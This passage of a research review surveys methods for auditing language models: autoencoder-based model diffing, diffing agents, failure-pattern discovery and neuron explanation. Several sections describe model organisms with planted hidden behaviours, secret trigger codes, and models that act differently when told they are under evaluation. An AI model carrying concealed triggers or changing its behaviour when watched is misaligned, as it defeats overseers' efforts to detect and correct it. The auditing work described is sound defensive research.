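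It's less clear that the autoencoder was necessary to find this. Jiang and colleagues also ran two methods that use only language models, one of which clusters the differences much as Kempf's pipeline does. The clustering method also found the invitations, with almost exactly the same gap. It found that Grok-4 acknowledges ambiguities too, but combined this with playfulness and several other traits in one long hypothesis, which had a gap of 17.8 points. In this case, the features mainly helped to separate habits that the language model had combined.

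In other comparisons, each approach found something that the other missed. The features revealed that answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often contained corrupted characters, though the software that stored the answers could have caused this. The language models reported that GPT-OSS-120B tends to add a short summary headed "TL;DR".

The features also detected changes within a single model. When a system prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was under evaluation, its answers to programming problems opened with a formal statement of the problem 23.4 points more often than without that prompt. Across five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the features suggested that newer models treat objects as people more often during role-play. The researchers wrote 185 new role-play prompts to test this, and a judge confirmed the trend.

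The cost advantage depends on the kind of comparison. These are the numbers of tokens, in millions, that each method used to generate its hypotheses:

| Comparison | Features | Language model, summarizing | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against many | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without a special prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

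The saving is seven- or eightfold when there are many models, but only about twofold otherwise. The autoencoder processes each answer once, and the program can reuse the result in every later comparison. A language model that compares answers directly has to reread them each time.

Counting also gives the same result whatever order the texts are in, while the language model's results changed with the order in the test with planted correlations. But language models did well when the planted difference was simple. When GPT-5 was given movie descriptions from one genre and from the others and had to name the genre, its answers averaged a similarity score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the top features. When the difference was a change of tone, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the top features scored 0.80.

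### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues ranked hypotheses by how much more often the behavior appeared in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues point out that this single number mixes up frequency and accuracy, the two scores they use instead. To define these exactly, let J(h, t) be the judge's verdict on the hypothesis h for a held-out prompt t. It is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other one, and 0 if it picks neither. Then

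frequency f = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / (number of prompts)

accuracy acc = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

The hypothesis that the Qwen copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. This means that the judge found the hypothesis relevant to 17 of the 500 held-out prompts and picked the fine-tuned copy every time. If the judge had been guessing, the chance of this would be about 1 in 131,000, so the difference is almost certainly real. But with only 17 cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80% by the usual statistical standard.

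We can recover the single number from the other two. The share of prompts on which the hypothesis is right is f × acc, and the share on which it is wrong is f × (1 − acc). The difference between them is

f × (2acc − 1)

The harmful advice scores 0.034 on this measure. The hypothesis that the copy's answers are shorter has a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, so it scores 0.73, more than twenty times higher. Ranking hypotheses by this score is reasonable if the goal is to describe a typical answer, but it's a bad way to look for rare and serious problems.

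Frequency also depends on the wording. The feature-based method described the same behavior as advice that is "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful, or goes against common best practices". This looser description applied to 17.2% of the prompts, compared with 3.4% for the stricter one, and was right on 96.5% of the prompts it applied to. So 3.4% isn't the rate at which the model does harm. It also depends on how many prompts gave the model an opportunity to do harm, presumably few in a collection of ordinary conversations.

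All these figures rely on the judge, so Kempf and colleagues checked some of them by direct counting. In the comparison of two Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite releases, 0.7% of the older model's answers contained a table, compared with 13.9% of the newer one's. The difference of 13.2 points is close to the 11.4% of held-out prompts on which the judge found the table hypothesis relevant. The share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Token counts confirmed that the Qwen copy had become brief.

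These checks are reassuring, but they cover only differences that a short program can detect. A short program can't count instances of unethical advice, for example. The judge may be less reliable on more abstract hypotheses like this, which are often the ones people care about most.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Jiang and colleagues concluded that features reveal larger differences at a lower cost, but Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equal. Both methods had similar average accuracies on the two model organisms, above 87%. On the Gemini releases, the only pair not altered for the experiment, the features did somewhat better, at 72.3% against 63.4%.

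The two methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three language models rated abstraction from 1 (claims about single words or symbols) to 5 (broad patterns of behavior). In the three experiments, average ratings ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 for the language-model pipeline and from 2.4 to 3.5 for the features. For example, the language model wrote that the newer Gemini release uses tables to organize information, while the features led to a hypothesis about pipe and hyphen characters.

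This more abstract hypothesis is easier to understand and just as accurate, though abstraction doesn't always make a hypothesis better. Low-level hypotheses can also mix relevant and incidental details. For example, one hypothesis generated from the features was that the Qwen copy uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The connecting words are probably just where the feature happened to be active, and not interesting in themselves.

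Comparing features can miss a difference that isn't at any particular place in the text. Only the language-model pipeline detected that the Qwen copy's answers were much shorter. The autoencoder records whether a feature appears somewhere in an answer, and it may have no feature for an answer's total length. With another model organism, the features did reflect shorter answers, but indirectly, through the end-of-text marker.

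I think the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

In Jiang's own results, the features did clearly better only when one model was compared with many others. When two models were compared, judges confirmed about the same share of hypotheses from each approach, and the hypotheses from the features together described as many of the answers as those from the language models, or slightly fewer. Kempf's experiments all compared two models.

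Kempf and colleagues also changed both methods. They gave the reader model the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They set the feature-based method to produce 40 hypotheses, up from at most ten in Jiang's version, and scored all the hypotheses on new prompts. For comparing two models, a language model that reads the answers is probably the better starting point, since it needs no autoencoder and its hypotheses are easier to read. The feature-based method becomes more attractive as the number of models grows, or when small formatting details matter.

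### Agents that write their own prompts

A prompt bank can reveal only the differences that its prompts bring out. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) instead describes a language model agent that sends its own prompts to both models, reads up to five answers from each and decides what to ask next. It has at most ten turns. The agent is told to assume that the models are identical until the evidence rules this out, to look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails, and to report that it found no difference if the hypothesis doesn't hold up. The researchers ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, starting each run with a different seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday or for help with a red wine stain.

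Because the agent can follow up on what it sees, its hypotheses describe both a behavior and the conditions under which it occurs. When a prompt asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the characters' genders and names. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro gave such numbers only if the prompt mentioned self-harm. A bank of ordinary conversations might contain very few prompts that would reveal either difference.

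These are some of the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the three most interesting findings for each pair of models from nearly 50, and the researchers confirmed several with spot checks.

To measure false positives, Google DeepMind gave the agent two identical models, so that any difference it reported had to be wrong. The researchers describe the rate as low, and expect it would fall substantially if one agent proposed the hypotheses and another tested them. The same agent now does both. It tests its hypothesis on new answers, which protects against coincidences in the first few, but it also chooses the tests and decides when to stop. Its instructions include a 5% significance level, which gives little protection against false positives if the agent considers dozens of patterns. Pope and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on prompts that the proposer never saw.

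The test with identical models also can't catch a subtler error, where the agent finds a real difference but is wrong about when it occurs. To test for this error, the researchers planted differences. They gave one of two identical models a secret instruction, such as to reply in French, avoid the letter "e" or use British spelling. The instruction applied only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as being under 30 words long or mentioning an animal. Another language model checked each prompt for the trigger, and when it was absent, the two models were exactly the same.

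A report earned half a point for the right behavior and half for the right trigger, or a quarter for a version that was too narrow. One agent reported that a model answered in French when the prompt was shorter than about 175 characters, and received full marks. Another agent was given a model that switched to British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake. The agent reported only that the other model was more likely to call itself Gemini, and scored zero. None of the 50 seed prompts contained a spelling mistake, so the agent would have had to think of including one.

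The agents were generally much better at naming the behavior than the trigger. One likely reason is that a single answer in French is enough to reveal the behavior, while the trigger could be any property of the prompt. For example, "What is the capital city of Australia?" is short, in English, and a question. The agent has to change one property at a time to find out which matters, and it can't run many such tests in ten turns. A trigger that is nearly always present is also easy to overlook. When the instruction was to use British spelling for English prompts, one agent described the spelling correctly but didn't mention the prompt's language. Google DeepMind warns that the gap might just reflect the triggers and behaviors that the researchers chose.

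They also tested whether agents need the second model. They planted subtler changes, such as making answers 10% longer or changing the indentation of Python code, and gave some agents access only to the altered model. Agents with both models almost always scored higher. In one case, an agent with both models correctly reported the change in indentation. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model kept naming cats and dogs Barnaby, which may well be true but was unrelated to the planted change. Without the original for comparison, the agent couldn't tell which oddities were new.

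### A trained behavior that every method missed

The most informative failure involves a copy of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the assumption is easy to see when a user asks what to wear to a wedding, yet neither of their methods found it. Google DeepMind's agents missed it too, although they could have asked the copy such a question themselves.

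Kempf and colleagues looked for the reason in their prompts. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to elicit an assumption about the user's gender, and only 57 rated high. They then collected 200 answers to each of these from both the copy and the original. Judges found the assumption in fewer than 7% of either model's answers, and the original's rate was, if anything, slightly higher. A second attempt, with 513 promising prompts out of nearly 20,000, also found no significant difference.

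On this evidence, the answers showed almost no trace of the behavior, so even a perfect reader would have missed it. The judge was inconsistent about phrases like "especially for women", which might have hidden a small effect but is unlikely to have hidden a large one. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a prompt bank aimed at gender might still reveal the difference. But someone would have to suspect the behavior before building that bank, and these methods are meant to find behaviors nobody suspects.

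This explanation doesn't apply to the agents, which weren't limited to a prompt bank. For them, Google DeepMind suggests that the copy differs from the original in many other ways, some of them more noticeable. The agents reported that the copy writes a single plain paragraph where the original uses headings and bullet points, omits the reminder that it is an AI when someone asks for help in a crisis, and answers puzzles without showing the work. The researchers confirmed several of these differences. Kempf's methods had found similar ones. Their hypothesis that the copy's answers are shorter applied to 83.0% of held-out prompts and was right 97.3% of the time.

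The agents' instructions probably made this worse. An agent may stop as soon as it has confirmed one difference, and this copy's first few answers already show a large one. Most runs would then end before the agent had any reason to ask about clothes.

Google DeepMind regards this as a failure of the model organism rather than the agent, with some justification. A reader of the post pointed out that the examples used to train the copy were short and plain, which would explain its style. The reader suggested telling the model that the user is a woman, then training it on the answers it gives, so that little except the assumption would change. That test would be fairer, but ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, and an auditor needs to find a hidden behavior despite them. A method that works only when the hidden behavior is the most conspicuous change would miss many important cases.

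Both explanations could be true. If the behavior rarely appears, the prompts need to cover more situations. If the proposer is listing other differences instead, it needs to be given that list and asked for more. VibeCheck's repeated rounds do something similar, but they focus on the answers its classifier gets wrong, which may have nothing to do with gender.

### Looking inside the models, or building the inputs

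When a behavior barely shows in a model's answers, the change in its weights may still reveal it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 fine-tuned copies of a model, each trained to mention a particular topic, such as professional basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that could be attached to any copy, so that the copy would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

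The test used 100 held-out copies. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how close each answer came to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, one of the models, the adapter averaged 4.76. The average was only 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from the copies' answers to 20 ordinary questions, asked without the code.

When the researchers trained an adapter to name the secret code instead, it failed on all 100 copies for each of the five models they tried. The codes were three random digits, so this is no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can name its topic by starting to do what it has learned to do, but to name the code it has to work backward from a detector to the input that sets it off, and a detector may not reveal that input, just as a program that checks a password doesn't reveal the password. They call this partly speculation, but the trigger was also the harder part for Google DeepMind's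 agents, which worked in a completely different way.

The adapter's main weakness is that it answers only the question it was trained to answer. On copies that had learned news stories, an adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25, while one trained on news stories scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training data might help. For now, the method works well when researchers already know what kind of change to look for, but is much less useful for discovering kinds they haven't thought of.

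Other methods use the models' internals or probabilities to decide where to look for differences. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that keeps only the strongest direction of the change in the weights, to isolate the trained behavior. A second method exaggerates the differences between the two models' word probabilities, so that words the fine-tuned model would rarely produce appear in the output. This could in principle help find a behavior like the assumption about gender.

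But a large difference in probabilities isn't always important. Kempf and colleagues searched for the points in an answer where the two Gemini releases' next-token probabilities differed most. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as whether an equation starts with one dollar sign or two.

A crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, learns features from two models at once. Some of these features may belong to only one of the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to models with different architectures and presents the resulting features as a first step that other methods have to validate.

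In *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025) use two models' gradients to adjust an input gradually until the models clearly disagree or clearly agree. A language model then reads a set of these inputs and explains when the two models diverge. The explanations were 18–24% more faithful to the models than those of the strongest alternative, and in user studies they scored 63.5% on a measure of how well people could predict the models' behavior.

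These experiments compared classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so it was easy to define a disagreement. Two chatbots almost never give exactly the same answer, so to use the method on them, a researcher would first have to decide which differences count as disagreements.

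## Finding where a model fails

When the correct answers are known, a program can sort a model's answers into right and wrong, so nobody has to decide which differences count. The remaining task is to find what the wrong answers have in common. The result is a failure pattern, a description of a group of inputs on which the model errs unusually often. For example, some networks for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These networks often miss a collapsed lung when there is no drain, as in patients who haven't been treated yet, and an overall accuracy score doesn't reveal this.

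Researchers look for failure patterns in two main ways. They can have a program group similar errors and then describe each group, or they can put the errors in a prompt and ask a language model what they have in common. The trade-off is much the same as the one between starting with features and starting with words when comparing two collections of text.

### Clustering the errors first

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the X-ray example in *Domino*, which describes an early clustering method for photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. For photographs, the program computes embeddings with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that a picture of a dog is close to the word "dog". It then assumes that each example i belongs to one of several groups j, and finds the groups that maximize

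Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(embeddingᵢ | j) · [P(labelᵢ | j) · P(predictionᵢ | j)]^γ

When γ is large, the examples in a group tend to share the same kind of error, such as predicting a bird where there is none, whereas a small γ mainly groups examples that look alike.

To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. The phrases come from a ready-made list, so the method can't describe anything that isn't on it.

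Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses, and Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first choice of phrase was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of weakness. But when the weakness came from a misleading correlation, as with the chest drains, a much simpler method that sorted the photographs by their true label and the model's prediction did better.

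A more general problem is that a model may fail on examples with similar embeddings for different reasons. Suppose a model gets three word problems wrong. In the first, about a train, it multiplies incorrectly. In the second, also about a train, it gives the travel time when the question asks for the distance. In the third, about a recipe, it gives the weight of the flour when the question asks for the cost. The second and third errors have the same cause, but an embedding of the questions will probably put the two train problems together.

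Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, try to keep clusters of errors from following topics. They have GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, then embed the description together with the question. This probably helps, but clusters can still follow topics. One cluster of GPT-5.2's own errors was labeled "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", which is a subject and not a mistake. The label doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge of that subject or the cluster contains unrelated mistakes that happen to share it.

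Descriptions tend to be too broad when the proposer sees only errors. If every error in a cluster involves fractions, the proposer may describe the cluster as "involves fractions", even if the model handles most fractions correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore show the proposer a few typical errors from the center of the cluster and some from its edge, pairing each edge error with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. If the errors involve different denominators and the paired questions involve equal ones, the proposer can write a narrower description.

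### Asking for patterns directly

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes MultiMon, an early system that gave the errors directly to a language model. Many image generators of the time used CLIP to encode their prompts. If two sentences with different meanings have almost the same CLIP embedding, the generator receives almost the same input for both, and at least one of the images will probably be wrong. MultiMon can therefore find errors without an answer key by looking for such pairs.

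MultiMon searched two collections of captions for pairs of sentences that CLIP encoded almost identically but a second text model encoded clearly differently. GPT-4 read 150 such pairs at a time and listed general types of failure. It found 14 in total, including ignoring negation and confusing quantities such as "a few" and "many".

GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs of sentences to test each of the 14 patterns. For 12 of the patterns, CLIP also represented the two sentences too similarly in at least half of the new pairs. Two of the researchers then examined images from four generators without knowing where the prompts came from. They found an error in 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% of pairs from a version that had started with random captions.

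In this case, GPT-4 did learn something from the examples, rather than only recalling CLIP's weaknesses from its training data. When Tong and colleagues asked language models for CLIP's failures without showing them any pairs, the models named only 2 of the 14, and only 29.3% of the new pairs based on their descriptions worked.

### Patterns that are too broad or too narrow

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures of whether a failure pattern is useful. Let W be the inputs that the model gets wrong, C the inputs it gets right, and G the inputs that match the pattern. Then

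coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of all errors that match the pattern. The error ratio is the number of errors for each correct answer among the matching inputs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 math problems and gets 200 wrong:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "needs more than one step" | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
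| "adds fractions with different denominators" | 60 | 30 | 30% | 2 |
| "adds sevenths to ninths" | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 |

Of the three patterns, only the middle one is worth knowing about. The first is too broad, because although it covers most of the errors, the model still solves three quarters of the problems that fit it, which is hardly worse than its usual 80%. The last is too narrow, because few people will ever need it and five problems are too few to establish an error rate.

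How high the error ratio should be depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues point out that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might justify a warning in medical diagnosis.

But researchers also have to compare the error ratio with the ratio for the whole dataset, which is 0.25 here. A label that fits right and wrong answers equally well has that same ratio, however accurately it describes the errors. If the model got 40% of all problems wrong, the overall ratio would be 0.67, and even the label "is a math problem" would pass a fixed threshold of 0.5.

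### Recovering known failure patterns

Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the matching questions wrong. They applied it to two datasets that already had labels. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions labeled by subject. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school math problems, each labeled with one of 49 curriculum standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. Any label that passed the threshold counted as a known failure pattern. In MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which covered 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together covered 37.6%.

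They then tested whether four methods could find these patterns without the labels:

- **Direct prompting** gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- **D5**, the system for comparing two collections of text, compares the questions the model got wrong with those it got right.
- **IntegrAI**, which Mozannar and colleagues introduced in 2023, clusters the questions by their embeddings and has a language model describe each cluster. It then looks for questions that fit the description but lie outside the cluster, and has the model revise the description to exclude them.
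- **Mapper graphs** divide the embeddings into small overlapping clusters. The program merges neighboring clusters that contain errors for as long as this increases coverage times error ratio, and GPT-4o describes the errors in each result.

Another model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The score, which the researchers call recall, is the best rating for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns. When a person rated the descriptions from direct prompting, the ratings differed from o3-mini's by only 0.05 on average. These were the scores:

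| Model and dataset (known patterns) | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet, MathCAMPS (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus, MathCAMPS (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU Math (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
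| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU Health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Descriptions that scored 4 were usually detailed enough to be useful, while those that scored 3 often lacked something important. One of IntegrAI's descriptions for abstract algebra, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", scored 3 and would fit almost any hard math problem. By this standard, none of the methods is reliable. The simplest method, direct prompting, did best overall, averaging about 3.6.

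That ranking is less reliable than it looks. The highest scores are for MMLU Math, where all five subjects passed the threshold and together covered every error. A method could score well there by listing the subjects in the dataset, without finding any difference between right and wrong answers. D5 looks for such a difference, which may be why it scored lower. The score also doesn't penalize false patterns, and direct prompting can't rule them out because it isn't given the correct answers. Finally, all the known patterns describe a question's topic, so the test can't measure whether a method would detect that a model often answers a different question from the one it was asked.

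Stringham and colleagues also tried giving each method the model's written reasoning along with the question. This raised the score in 10 of 27 comparisons and lowered it in 15. D5's score for GPT-4o fell from 2.67 to 1.33. Where scores fell, the descriptions were more often about how complex a problem was or how many steps it took, so the extra information seems to have made the descriptions too broad.

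### Teaching the patterns to people

One use of failure patterns is to warn people when not to rely on a model. Mozannar and colleagues taught people the patterns that IntegrAI found for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then had them answer MMLU questions with the model's help. Their accuracy didn't improve. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, because someone may realize that the model is probably wrong and still not know the right answer.

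They repeated the study with the same patterns, but asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They answered the same questions before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so some might have improved just by thinking about the questions twice.

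The results for individual subjects suggest that the wording of the patterns mattered. Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, which the patterns mentioned, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, which they didn't. People had been taught that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they may have thought that this included moral scenarios. A pattern with unclear limits can therefore make people trust a model more in cases where it fails.

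### Diagnosing errors one at a time

The topic of a question may have little to do with why a model got it wrong. In an example from *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 in all three possible orders, but its final answer included only one of those orders. A method that clusters questions might report a weakness in algebra, but the main problem was an incomplete answer.

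ErrorMap starts by analyzing each error separately. A judge model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. A model given another prompt then groups these labels into categories, one batch at a time, and revises the categories as more labels come in. Finally, ErrorMap assigns every error to a category, and it can repeat the process within each category to find subtypes.

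ErrorAtlas has 17 categories of error, found by applying this method to about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common are leaving out something required (15.6% of errors), misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%). On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculating or miscounting, so a low score on such a benchmark does not always mean poor reasoning.

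These categories describe how a model fails, while coverage and error ratio measure where it fails. "Faulty logic" can help a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to ask the model a particular question. We also can't calculate an error ratio for this category, because ErrorMap analyzes only wrong answers. Correct answers may also contain skipped steps and omissions, and if they contain just as many, these flaws may not be what made the other answers wrong.

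The judge may also invent a reason, because it is told that the answer was marked wrong and asked to explain why. For example, one question was "what does tasmar contain". GPT-4o named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug and explained what it does. The reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, so the judge diagnosed an "Omission of Required Ingredient List". Calling the question unclear would have been at least as reasonable. ErrorMap's instructions do allow the judge to report no error, but a judge that takes the reference answer as correct has little reason to do so.

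Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by rewording its instructions and comparing the labels. They checked 100 pairs of labels by hand, and in 25 of them the two labels named different errors. They suggest this is partly because a single mistake can reasonably have several names. In a separate check, another model accepted about 91% of the judge's analyses. This is limited evidence that the analyses are correct, since two incompatible explanations can both sound plausible. A better test of an explanation would be to insert the supposed difficulty into problems the model already solves and see whether the model starts to fail.

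### Searching for new failures

An existing dataset has the same limitation as a prompt bank, so Huang and colleagues' system, ProbeLLM, writes new questions. It starts from benchmark questions, then repeatedly either writes a question on a topic it hasn't covered yet or makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. The model that writes the questions can run Python code and search the web to check the correct answers.

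To decide which earlier question to build on, the program gives each candidate v that grew out of a question u the score

E(v)/N(v) + β√(ln N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of times the program has built on a question, and E is the number of resulting questions that the tested model got wrong. The first term favors questions that have led to many failures, and the second favors questions the program has rarely built on.

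The search found more varied failures than the benchmarks it started from. It produced 10 clusters of errors for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4 from the benchmarks for each model. But for the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures didn't fit into any cluster. Some of these may be isolated mistakes, and others may have a common cause that the embedding doesn't capture.

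Because the program looks for failures, its results are weak evidence of how a model performs in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 got 29% of the program's questions wrong, but would presumably do better on questions not selected for difficulty. Coverage is also hard to interpret, since a cluster may be large only because the program wrote many versions of the same question.

Some of the apparent failures may be due to wrong reference answers. People who checked a sample of the questions judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If that rate holds for the questions for GPT-5.2, wrong reference answers could account for up to a fifth of its apparent failures. This matters more as models improve, because real errors become rarer while wrong reference answers may not.

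### Failure patterns written as code

A failure pattern can also be a short program. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, have a language model write Python functions that recognize a model's typical errors while it is still producing an answer. They call these functions prefix filters. Their method, PALLA, works as follows:

1. The model being studied generates some outputs, for example 50 programs in MLIR, a language used in building compilers.
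2. A compiler checks which ones are valid, and the program groups the invalid ones by their error message.
3. GPT-5.4 mini reads valid and invalid outputs and writes filters for each group.
4. The program runs each filter on the samples. If it misses the errors or rejects valid outputs, GPT-5.4 mini tries again, and the program discards filters that keep failing.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this produced 20 filters for MLIR, which caught 74.2% of the model's invalid programs. The best three caught 51.7%. One filter, which looks for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, such as `torch.aten.softmax`, caught 35.0%. So this model's mistakes in MLIR were highly repetitive. In other combinations of model and task, the best three filters caught between 0% and 75.5% of the errors. The lowest figure was for Gemma 3 12B writing TypeScript, where 95% of the outputs were already valid, leaving too few errors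 to learn from.

Removing common errors can also expose others. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 500 TypeScript solutions, 260 failed with the same syntax error. With the first filters in place, only 7 did, but failures from another error rose from 23 to 51. Kim and colleagues therefore learned new filters from the remaining errors, for three rounds in total.

Anyone can check a filter exactly, which is its main advantage over a sentence. It always gives the same result on the same text, and in MLIR and TypeScript a compiler determines whether the output is valid. Coverage and error ratio are then simple counts that need no judge.

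An exact rule can still be a poor explanation. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that starts with blank space. This works because outputs from that model that start this way are almost always empty. Gemma often puts a blank line before a good solution, so the same filter would reject most of its answers. The MLIR filters caught 69.4% of errors by the model they were written for, but only 24.4% of errors by other models. For summaries that were supposed to leave out private data, the figures were much closer, 83.4% and 68.1%, because all the models tended to reveal names in similar phrases.

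Filters also can't express everything a sentence can. A short function can detect a nonexistent operation, but not an argument that misses the point of a question. Prefix filters check only the beginning of an output, so if `list.print` is an error but `list.printAll` is valid, a filter that stops the model at `list.print` also blocks `list.printAll`. The quality of a filter depends on the test that defines an error. If the test is whether a TypeScript program compiles, a program that compiles but solves the wrong problem counts as a success.

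## Explaining what internal components respond to

A language model can describe the inputs that activate a neuron or feature in much the same way as it describes the inputs on which a model fails. A program runs a large amount of text through the network and keeps short excerpts in which the neuron or feature was active. The language model reads these excerpts, with the active tokens marked, and writes a sentence describing what they have in common.

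### Explain, simulate, correlate

The method goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, who applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron. It then received the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. This step is called simulation. With aᵢ for the true activation at token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the simulation score is the correlation

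score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

Suppose a neuron responds to military words, and the text is "The general fed troops soup". The table shows made-up activations from 0 to 10, and simulations based on two different explanations:

| Token | True activation | Simulated from "military terms" | Simulated from "nouns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| general | 6 | 8 | 5 |
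| fed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| troops | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| soup | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every column averages 3. The true activations differ from this average by −3, 3, −2, 5 and −3, and the simulation from "military terms" differs by −3, 5, −3, 4 and −3. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 9 + 15 + 6 + 20 + 9 = 59. The squared differences add up to 56 and 68, so the score is 59/√(56 × 68), or about 0.96.

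The explanation "nouns" scores 25/√(56 × 30), or about 0.61, even though it is far too broad. The score is this high because two of the three nouns in the example sentence are military, and it would be much lower on ordinary text. A simulation score therefore depends on the text chosen as well as the explanation.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanations using the neurons' activations on them. Later methods developed this idea much further.

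A high score shows that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role implied by even GPT-4's most confident explanations.

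### Cheaper scores for features

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model has to predict a number for every token. This is a bigger problem for sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses simpler tests. A feature is zero on nearly all text, so a description that predicts whether it is active captures most of its behavior.

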